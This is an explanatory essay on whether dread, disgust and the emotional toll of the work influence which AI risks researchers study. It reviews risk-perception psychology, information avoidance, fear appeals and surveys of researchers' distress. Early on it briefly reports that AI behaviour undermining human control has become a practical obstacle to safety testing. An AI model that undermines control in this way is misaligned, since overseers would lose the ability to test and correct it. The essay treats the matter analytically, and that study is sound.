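# How dread, disgust and emotional cost affect which AI risks researchers study

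## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how people might prevent it. The harms include deliberately started pandemics, sexual images of children, chatbots that encourage suicide and machines that nobody can switch off. Many people find these things frightening, revolting or exhausting to think about for long. The question is whether those feelings change which risks attract researchers, papers and money, or whether attention depends mostly on other factors, such as law, the supply of data and the demands of a scientific career. Few people have studied AI researchers' feelings directly, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence could answer the question.

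### The main kinds of AI risk

A threat model describes who or what would cause a particular harm from AI, and by what steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems like chatbots, which can do many different tasks) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

The threat model for weapons and cyberattacks is that an AI system gives someone with bad intentions skills they would otherwise lack. A novice might obtain laboratory instructions for working with a pathogen, or a criminal group might use a system to search software for flaws. Malicious use also includes sexual abuse material, which people make by using image and video generators to create sexual depictions of children or to undress real people in photographs ("nudification"). Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore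 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report a great increase in such incidents. They blame freely downloadable video models and some commercial services that lack effective safeguards.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to do this. By July, Casper and colleagues were calling AI behaviour that undermines control a major practical obstacle to safety testing.

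Other harms can occur without malicious use or malfunction. Chatbots can erode their users' skills, foster dependence or reinforce a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs, and they have played a part in suicides. AI systems can also discriminate by treating some groups worse than others, often because they learned from records of people doing the same. Power could become concentrated if whoever owns the strongest systems gains wealth and influence that nobody else can check.

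Two more kinds of risk, both less familiar, are s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed so far, and harm to AI systems themselves, which researchers discuss under the name "AI welfare". AI welfare presupposes that such systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and it fits badly into ordinary risk assessment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, including AI welfare, but none of the ten areas of harm on their rating scale covered harm to an AI. They left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low scores as a judgment of its importance. A risk can therefore be left out of a comparison because of how a survey was designed, even if nobody avoided it out of dread or disgust.

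### Who decides what gets studied

A researcher picks a project, but usually from a menu that other people have drawn up.

Laboratories control the most capable models and increasingly pay for outside work on them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and lists research directions the company finds promising. Foundations and rich donors matter at least as much. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that even the big donors outside the laboratories have much of their wealth invested in AI.

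Conferences influence the range of risks researchers choose from through the papers their reviewers accept. *Whose Safety?* (2026) shows that almost half of the AI ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, concern privacy, while papers at conferences devoted to ethics and fairness are spread across governance, participation and accountability.

Governments also choose which AI risks to study. In February 2025 the UK government (2025) told Parliament that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced in a press release that a new team there would study, among other crimes, the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute took on about the most repugnant subject available and set aside one that is much easier to handle, which counts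 against the view that institutions avoid repugnant subjects. The government gave security and public expectations as its reasons. This is only one decision, and it is not evidence of how the staff felt.

Feelings could influence decisions at any of these points. If a student is reluctant to study a subject, the field loses one student, but a reluctant grantmaker or programme chair could keep many people who feel no reluctance from studying it.

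### Dread, disgust and distress

People often run three feelings together when they call a risk "hard to think about".

Dread is fear of a future outcome. A person can dread a pandemic and still enjoy studying the statistics of disease surveillance. Disgust is revulsion that prompts a person to avoid a subject because it feels contaminating or morally foul. It can arise even when the work would be safe and the outcome far from catastrophic. Distress from the work comes from tasks such as reading transcripts, viewing images or spending months on a scenario of cruelty. Emotional cost means both the distress a person feels from working on a subject and the distress they expect to feel. The expectation alone may keep them from working on it.

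Red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully so that developers can fix the faults, shows why it is useful to distinguish dread of AI catastrophe from distress caused by the work itself. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how red-teamers role-play with a model until it produces something disturbing, document what they saw and how harmful it could be, and then start again. It argues that because red-teamers help create the material, they face different mental health risks from content moderators, who review what others have made. A red-teamer may have no particular dread of AI catastrophe and still be distressed by the work. Better counselling or shorter shifts might help with that distress, but would do little for someone who lies awake worrying about human extinction.

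These feelings can also have opposite effects. Disgust, by definition, prompts people to keep away. Dread is less predictable, since a frightened person may avoid the danger or may set everything else aside to work on it.

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has described first setting aside the risks of AI and later turning to them. In his August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a preprint of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood the arguments but had not absorbed them emotionally, and he continued the same research, "somehow looking the other way". He had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, TIME reported, and took months to adjust. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years.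 He feared for his 20-month-old grandchild and could no longer dismiss the danger, so he began reading about AI safety in earnest.

Bengio's account is candid, but it also shows how hard such evidence is to use. His beliefs and feelings changed in the same few months, so nobody can tell which of them changed his research focus. His earlier neglect of the danger also has an ordinary explanation, since a danger that seems a century away can reasonably wait. And part of his distress came from the thought that he had spent his career building something destructive. That threat to his self-image is different from dread of the outcome, and it would weigh far less on a newcomer.

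Some critics make the reverse complaint. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports the writer Reisner's objection that Bengio spoke about catastrophes years away and did not meaningfully address the harm chatbots are already doing to mental health. The same article cites a keynote in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that researchers focus too much on the risks they have nightmares about. So some observers think fear drives researchers away from terrible possibilities, while others think it keeps researchers focused on them. Both could be right about different people. But the claim that emotion affects what gets studied is compatible with any pattern of research, unless whoever makes it says beforehand which feeling is at work and whether it should draw researchers toward a risk or away from it.

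### Research skew

Research skew is a gap between the attention a risk gets and the attention justified by its severity, likelihood and tractability (how much progress a given amount of effort would produce). A risk can get too little attention or too much. Researchers can try to measure the attention a risk gets by counting papers, people or grants, but how much it deserves is a judgement, and a claim of skew is only as reliable as that judgement.

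*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible yardstick. In it, 53 specialists rated technical research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of a severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave a score out of 25. Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, at 20.22. The specialists rated eight areas, including supply-chain security and working out the internal mechanisms of models, as highly important but not tractable on that budget.

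Those eight show why it may not be a mistake for a risk to get little attention, since a funder with $10 million could think a problem grave and still sensibly put the money elsewhere. The measure is rough, because only about a tenth of the people invited took part and the runner-up's score rests on three raters. The harm threshold also suits some risks much better than others, since a great deal of abuse or psychological damage could occur without 100 deaths. Saeri and colleagues covered a far wider range of harms and put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for concentration of power, if nobody takes new precautions. But they did not ask about tractability, so their figures can't show how much research either risk deserves.

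Even with a perfect measure, unequal attention would not necessarily mean neglect. On child safety and image-based abuse, Casper and colleagues consider the science "comparatively mature", and see the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that others cannot easily remove. If they are right, a shortage of new papers there could mean that the remaining work is mostly engineering and enforcement. Counting papers from only one research community can also make a topic look neglected when another community studies it. AI safety and AI ethics have separate literatures, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that effects on labour and the environment feature much more in the ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk appear only in the safety papers.

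Feelings may also affect the expert severity ratings used to judge whether research attention is proportionate. Saeri and colleagues found that overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th when experts named their top concerns but 20th by rated severity, and they suggest that salience may explain part of the difference. They also suspect that raters could picture security disasters more readily than slow social change. If dread inflates experts' severity estimates, research that follows those estimates will look proportionate despite the bias.

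### What a claim of emotional bias has to show

A claim that emotion skews research needs three links, and evidence for one of them does not stand in for the others.

1. The subject evokes the feeling in the people who could study, fund or review it. A survey of the general public does not establish this, because specialists may have chosen the field partly for their strong stomachs, or may have got used to it.
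2. The feeling changes what those people choose. Plenty of doctors and detectives dislike what they see and carry on. The useful evidence would compare people with similar skills, pay and beliefs who differ in how the subject makes them feel, or would change the emotional cost and watch whether choices change with it.
3. Those choices change what the field produces. If someone equally able takes the place of each person who turns away, the output stays the same.

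Bengio's essay addresses the first two links, for one researcher looking back, but not the third. The argument about red-teamers concerns only the feeling. A study that found fewer papers on more disgusting subjects would show a pattern in the output, but not whether anyone's feelings had produced it.

That last gap is where the rival explanations come in. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI developers and technical researchers have overlooked deskilling and addiction among users, and they offer five reasons, none of them emotional. They concede that the list rests heavily on their own perception, so the unemotional explanations are not obviously better tested than the emotional one. With theirs folded in, the main rivals are:

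- law and regulation, which oblige companies to deal with some harms and restrict who may handle some material
- tractability, including the pull of problems that yield quick results
- measurability, since an abusive image is easier to identify than a slow loss of skill
- access to data, benchmarks and models
- career reward, above all the pressure to publish
- funding and commercial interest, including industry's influence on universities
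- division of labour between fields and institutions
- secrecy, where people do the work but hold back the results
- sincere disagreement about how likely a risk is

Some evidence supports the last of these. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Someone who shares LeCun's forecast has a reason to work on other things even if they aren't squeamish about extinction.

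But the study reconstructs the arguments guests made in public, filling in unstated premises, and Koçak and colleagues note that the private reasoning behind an opinion may differ. Bengio thinks it is human nature to take comfort in reassuring arguments when the alternative is horrible. If so, a low estimate of the risk could itself result from avoidance. Similarly, public disgust helps bring about some legal prohibitions, which a researcher may then obey without feeling anything in particular. The most informative comparisons would therefore be between subjects that are alike in law, data, tractability and perceived likelihood but differ in how they make people feel. Such pairs are hard to find among AI risks, so much of the usable evidence comes from other fields.

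## How dread draws attention to a risk

Some of the oldest of that evidence comes from the 1970s, when a group of psychologists in Oregon studied how people judge the risks of technologies such as nuclear reactors, handguns and lawnmowers. They wanted to know why people tolerate some technologies that kill thousands every year and campaign against others that kill hardly anyone. Part of their answer was dread, and most claims that frightening risks get more than their share of attention are still based on this idea. The volunteers were mostly members of the public, and the studies measured their opinions, not what anyone chose to work on.

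### How the psychometric method works

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) set out what psychologists call the psychometric method. Its volunteers, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the exercise with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. It kept the original wording almost unchanged and printed the earlier results beside its own.

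Volunteers first rate the overall risk of each hazard, giving the least risky a 10 and a hazard they consider twice as risky a 20. Then they rate every hazard on nine seven-point scales. One scale runs from risks people choose to risks they don't, and another from risks that kill people one at a time to risks that kill many at once. The researchers average the ratings on each scale, giving each hazard a profile of nine numbers.

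The scales overlap a good deal. Hazards that people rate as catastrophic, for example, also tend to be the ones they rate as fatal. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for such overlaps. With two factors, the model for a hazard h and a scale s is roughly

rating(h, s) = a(s) × D(h) + b(s) × U(h) + remainder

once the researchers have put all the scales on a common footing. D(h) and U(h) are the hazard's positions on the two factors. The numbers a(s) and b(s), called loadings, show how closely the scale follows each factor. A loading of 0.90 means that the factor accounts for about 81% (0.90 squared) of the differences between hazards on that scale. The calculation produces only numbers, so researchers have to name the factors themselves, by looking at which scales load most heavily.

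They came to call these factors dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard that scores high on unknown risk is new, causes delayed harm, and is poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed to it. The table below, based on Fox-Glassman and Weber's figures, gives the average ratings for nuclear power and motor vehicles in 2013 and each scale's loading on the dread factor in both studies.

| Scale (what a 7 means) | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Dread loading, 1978 | Dread loading, 2013 |
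|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.15 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | −0.24 | −0.88 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 5.70 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 5.97 | 4.10 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
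| Certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Of the 30 hazards, nuclear power was rated the most dreaded, the least voluntary, the least controllable and the most likely to be fatal. Only commercial aviation was rated slightly more catastrophic. The overall ranking of risks had barely changed in 35 years.

The volunteers in 2013 gave higher overall risk ratings to hazards that scored higher on the dread factor, and lower ratings to those that scored higher on the unknown factor. The two differences were about the same size. So dangers that were dreadful and well understood alarmed the volunteers most, with handguns at the top. Seventy-five people is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI must alarm people because it is new.

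### Lay people and risk assessors

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1981) compared members of the League of Women Voters, students and members of a service club with a small group of professional risk assessors. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, and the service club ranked it eighth. The professionals rated nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power riskier.

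The psychologists found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The professionals' ratings followed those estimates so closely that the professionals seem to have meant little more by "risk" than annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. But the psychologists could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from how dreaded and how lethal these two groups thought a hazard was, and from their guesses at how many people it would kill in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

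Almost 40% of respondents guessed that nuclear power would cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter guessed at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the coming year were about two million to one.

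The comparison doesn't quite show that the public was emotional and the experts were rational. The figure of 3,300 leaves out deaths that come later, such as those from cancer, which lay people may well have counted. Annual deaths are also a poor measure of any hazard whose harm lies mostly in a rare disaster. Engineered pandemics and loss of control over AI would both have scored close to zero on the experts' measure.

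By the time of Slovic's 1987 review in *Science*, the dread factor covered lack of control, catastrophe, fatal consequences, feelings of dread and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The review reported that the higher a hazard scored on this factor, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. This is probably the best reason to think that dread draws attention to a risk. If governments respond to such demands, dread among voters could bring money to a subject even when the scientists who study it don't feel that dread.

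### Does the dread factor measure dread?

Fischhoff and colleagues first called the dread factor "Severity", and their 1978 results show why. The scale for fatal consequences correlated most strongly with the factor, at 0.91. The dread scale correlated with it at only 0.60, and slightly more strongly with the other factor, at 0.67.

Another problem is that the dread scale refers to people in general, not to the rater. Raters judge whether a risk is one that "people have learned to live with" and can think about fairly calmly, or one for which people have great dread, "on the level of a gut reaction". A risk assessor could give nuclear power a high score without feeling any dread. This matters for *Rating the Risks*, where the professionals' average ratings on the nine scales were much like everyone else's, yet none of the nine was related to how risky they judged a hazard to be. They may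 have felt dread and set it aside, or felt none and known that other people did.

In a doctoral thesis, *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tried to separate emotion from severity in an experiment with 1,838 respondents from 28 countries. Some filled in a neutrally worded questionnaire and others an emotionally worded one. The questions covered six hazards: aspirin, vaccines, smoking, uranium mining, nuclear reactor accidents and fossil fuels. If the dread factor measured emotion, the emotional wording should have raised ratings on most of its scales.

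The emotional wording hardly changed ratings of dread or of how severe the consequences would be, except that it raised ratings of global catastrophe for fossil fuels. It did change how much people thought exposure to aspirin, vaccines and smoking was a matter of choice, and how much control they thought they had over uranium mining and reactor accidents. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is mainly an unemotional judgement of severity, with a separate emotional part tied to control and choice. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had argued for years that the factor contains little emotion.

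Smoking is a good illustration. Respondents thought it about as deadly as a reactor accident and about as voluntary as taking an aspirin.

Still, the experiment may not have been able to detect the emotion that matters. A few loaded words probably add little to the feelings of someone who has been horrified by reactor accidents since Chernobyl, and that old horror could raise severity ratings equally in both groups. In a separate task, Griffiths asked how serious each hazard's consequences were, and the emotional version did affect the answers. But the "neutral" statements in that task mentioned benefits or played down the harm, while the emotional ones stressed the bad side, so the two groups read different information as well as different wording.

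Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo got a partly similar result in *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026). They analysed Americans' views of four topics: Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophe, fatality and dread went together for all four, while lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two. Because the researchers analysed each topic separately, their factors describe how opinions differ between people, whereas the 1978 factors describe how average opinions differ between hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that such averages can make individuals look more consistent than they are.

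Even if AI safety researchers concentrated on subjects that score high on the dread factor, those scores couldn't reveal a bias. The factor consists largely of severity, so a sensible field would choose roughly the same subjects anyway.

### Feelings as a shortcut

Better evidence for the role of emotion comes from work on the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing or an idea by the good or bad feeling it evokes. For example, a person who has a bad feeling about nuclear power uses that feeling to judge how risky it is, which is much quicker than working through accident statistics. The person also uses the same feeling to judge how useful nuclear power is.

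If this is right, people who think a technology is risky should also think it has little benefit, even though dangerous technologies are often useful, which is why people tolerate them. Alhakami and Slovic reported this inverse pattern in 1994. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues, including Slovic, found that it grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. They also found that telling people about a technology's benefits changed their view of its risks, even though they had learned nothing new about the risks.

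Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between rated risk and rated benefit across their 30 hazards. This counts against the theory, but less than it first appears to, because one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so no individual's feeling could have influenced both ratings.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named a related tendency "probability neglect". When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and hardly consider how likely it is. In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, volunteers given hypothetical choices would pay only a little more to avoid a 99% chance of a painful electric shock than a 1% chance. When the threat was losing money, the amount they would pay rose steeply with the probability.

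After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal road accidents rose for a year. They may have switched because they feared a vivid but improbable death, or because people feel in control when driving their own car, which is Griffiths's explanation.

Probability neglect would partly support Tufekci's complaint that AI researchers concentrate on the risks they have nightmares about. But paying attention to an unlikely disaster doesn't prove neglect. A 1% chance of killing a billion people amounts to ten million expected deaths, and a researcher who felt no dread could prioritize the risk on that basis. Researchers would be showing neglect if new evidence cut the estimated chance to a tenth of its previous value and none of them changed their priorities.

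### What people fear about AI

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the psychometric method to AI. They wrote 71 one-line scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" and "considers humans as a threat". About 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, each rated a random 15 scenarios on how likely they were, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

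The public rated the scenarios as riskier than the experts did (an average of 35 versus 19) and less beneficial (−5 versus 15), although the experts thought the scenarios were more likely to come true. Perceived risk also influenced the public's overall verdicts more than the experts'. Perceived benefit still had more influence than risk in both groups, about twice as much for the public and three times as much for the experts.

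In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, so if the affect heuristic is the cause, it seems to have influenced the experts less. Brauner and colleagues suggest instead that the correlation arises because people want their opinions to be consistent with one another.

The public gave the scenario in which AI "destroys humanity" a risk rating of 42, well below misuse by criminals (68), AI that supervises people's private lives (67), and AI that decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal (58). This suggests that dread did not dominate their answers. The experts rated the risk of humanity's destruction at only 31, but they thought it extremely unlikely (−76) and extremely bad (−81), so they had probably discounted the risk for its low probability. The public rated the end of humanity as somewhat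 less bad than surveillance of their private lives (−43 against −51), which is hard to take at face value. Half of them finished the whole survey in under ten minutes, and single questions answered at that speed may not capture much of what people think about extinction.

The survey had no dread scale, so it can't show where AI risks would fall on the older map of hazards. Its experts also don't represent safety researchers well, because Brauner and colleagues recruited academics from across AI, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of the field. People who are frightened of AI may be less likely to make a career of building it, so the experts may have been calmer than the public before they became experts. American surveys show a similar gap between experts and the public. According to Communications of the ACM, the Pew Research Center found that only 15% of AI experts are more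 concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, a far smaller share than among the public.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other harms?

Some critics of AI safety worry more about which risks people fear than about how much they fear them. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a milder point, saying that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

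In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five news headlines, each with its opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how great their impact would be, and in the third they rated all three.

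The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause them. The second experiment gives the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

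Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi summarizes this by saying that people are much more worried about present risks. That summary fits the ratings of likelihood and capability, but participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

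So among the public, reading extinction news once doesn't seem to reduce other worries. But the original complaint was largely about resources, and these experiments can't settle that. People could report more worry about everything at once, but a researcher who spends three years on loss of control can't spend them on chatbots and suicide. Grants and conference places are limited too. Reading five headlines is also far less exposure than a career among colleagues who often talk about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the general public, not researchers. Brauner and colleagues asked their experts for their scientific subdiscipline, but not why they had chosen it. A more direct experiment would ask researchers, before they picked their next project, to rate their own dread of each AI threat model separately from its severity and likelihood.

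Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. One reason they give is that people avoid thinking about death.

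## When fear makes people avoid a subject

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death. If so, a risk could get less attention because it is frightening. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of avoidance for decades, mostly in patients, investors and students.

### Choosing not to know

In *Information Avoidance*, a review of the research, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) show that people often turn down free information. Economists have traditionally assumed that people would do this only when ignorance gave them a strategic advantage, since information can improve their decisions and they can ignore it if it doesn't. The review explains the avoidance largely by the fact that beliefs themselves make people happy or miserable. Someone who learns that they have a fatal illness feels worse from that day on, whatever they do with the news, and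 they can put off that feeling by not finding out.

Golman and colleagues call avoidance active only if the person knows that the information exists and either has free access to it or would refuse it even if it were free. The second condition excludes patients who skip an expensive test only to save money. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, participants could give up $10 to avoid learning their results from tests for two herpes viruses. Five percent did so for one virus and 16% for the other, which most participants considered more serious.

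People can also get information and then stop thinking about it or find fault with it. In a 1967 experiment, smokers listened to speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. They pressed more eagerly during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one saying it does. Bengio similarly describes reading Russell's book and then "looking the other way."

People are much more likely to avoid news when they think they can't do anything about it. In one study that Golman and colleagues describe, 33–47% of people were willing to take a test for a disease with no treatment, while 80–93% were willing when a treatment existed.

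Avoidance can also spread through a group. The economist Roland Bénabou has a mathematical model in which the members of a team all ignore warning signs about a project because each feels better while the team is optimistic. This could plausibly happen in an AI company, though the model doesn't show that it does.

Most choices of research topic don't meet the second condition for active avoidance. Studying a risk takes years, so a researcher who picks another subject may be avoiding bad news or may just have a better use for the time. Refusing to read a free ten-page summary of the risk would be much better evidence of avoidance.

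### The test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is a hereditary brain disorder that reduces healthy life expectancy to about 50. The child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether a person will develop it, and takes little money or time. Yet *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) reports that fewer than 10% of people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Its data cover about 1,000 at-risk Americans, according to CNN (2016).

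No cure existed at the time of the study, but a test result would still have helped people decide whether to have children or when to retire. People who knew they had the disease did make different decisions. People who hadn't been tested made much the same decisions as those who had tested negative. They also greatly underestimated their own chance of having the disease, according to a 2012 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

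This optimism could explain why so few people take the test. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that worry takes away one unit of happiness for every percentage point of risk a person believes they face. Someone who has a 50% risk and believes that figure loses 50 units. If they take the test, they are equally likely to lose 100 units or none, which also averages 50. The test doesn't increase their worry on average, so even a small practical benefit is a reason to take it. But someone with the same risk who has persuaded themselves it is 10% loses only 10 units, and taking the test would increase their average loss by 40. They are better off without it unless planning their life correctly is worth more than 40 units to them.

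Oster and colleagues suggest a model of this kind, in which people hold whatever beliefs make them happiest overall, after accounting for the bad decisions those beliefs cause. They also found that people at higher risk of the disease took the test more often. But in an older study of breast cancer patients, women whose symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were stable. So avoidance doesn't always increase with danger.

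The same behaviour is harder to spot in an AI researcher. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% can take the risk seriously and still save for a pension, because the pension is only useful if the catastrophe doesn't happen. So saving isn't evidence of avoidance, even though it may make them look like the people who avoided the Huntington's test.

### Does fear backfire when people feel helpless?

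In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential model of how people respond to frightening messages. In the model, people first consider how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they give the message no further thought. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would protect them and whether they could do it. If they think they can protect themselves, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. So in Witte's model, frightening people who feel helpless can do more harm than good.

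The second half of Witte's model seems to apply to AI catastrophe, because the threat is extreme and most people can do very little about it, but the evidence for that half is weak. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 papers with about 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one ended up ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they also told people how to protect themselves, as Witte would expect. But they still worked without that advice, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired.

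That is a serious problem for the claim that extinction warnings drive people into denial. It doesn't quite rule the claim out, because a message can leave out advice without making anyone feel helpless. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung already knows they could quit, but someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has no such obvious remedy.

These experiments also put the message in front of people, whereas outside a laboratory someone who fears bad news can change the channel or never open the article. Frightening messages could therefore persuade the people who receive them while some other people avoid them. Such avoidance would matter more than persuasion for the choice of research topics, since students aren't required to read about extinction.

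### Effort and numbness

People may also avoid thinking about suffering because it is hard work. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) ran 11 studies with 1,204 people in all. Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards with pictures of people. If they drew from one deck, they had to try to feel what the person in the picture was feeling, while the other deck only required them to describe the person.

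Participants usually chose to describe rather than empathise. In Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us*, Cameron attributes this mainly to mental effort, rather than to the usual explanation that people fear empathy will sadden them or cost them something. People avoided empathy even when it meant sharing a pleasant emotion. When Cameron and colleagues raised people's confidence in their ability to empathise, the avoidance disappeared. So a researcher's reluctance to dwell on mass death might come from mental effort rather than horror, and practice might reduce it. However, the volunteers were only choosing cards, so the findings may not apply to a decision as big as choosing a career.

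Cameron's co-author Julian Scheffer suggested that effort may also help explain why people respond weakly to mass suffering, as in the Covid-19 pandemic. He was commenting on later studies of compassion, which Neuroscience News describes in *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others*. Psychologists call this weak response numbing. As the number of victims grows, people feel less for each one, and sometimes less altogether. In a well-known 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 to charity after reading about one hungry girl and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. But a larger replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues in 2023 didn't find the effect, so it may be much weaker than the 2007 result suggests.

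Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne found a possible cause of numbing in 2011. Their volunteers felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one, but only when they expected to be asked for money. They seem to have held back their feelings because caring about eight children would have been expensive.

Numbing could lead researchers to neglect a risk without causing them any distress. A researcher who feels much the same about a million deaths as about a billion may give extinction too low a priority, yet have no trouble studying it, and numbness might even make the work easier to bear.

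### Distress among people who work on AI risk

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from a podcast by 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers tackling global problems. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The published results don't separate people who work on AI from the rest.

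The median respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list. Fifty-two percent said such difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

Other complaints were more common than fear of catastrophe. Sixty-eight percent had trouble switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job), 59% had experienced burnout and 56% felt guilt. Only 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 22% a fear of their own or other people's deaths. Many young people in competitive jobs would report trouble switching off and self-doubt, even if their work had nothing to do with catastrophe. So we can't conclude that dread is pushing 45% of the field towards leaving.

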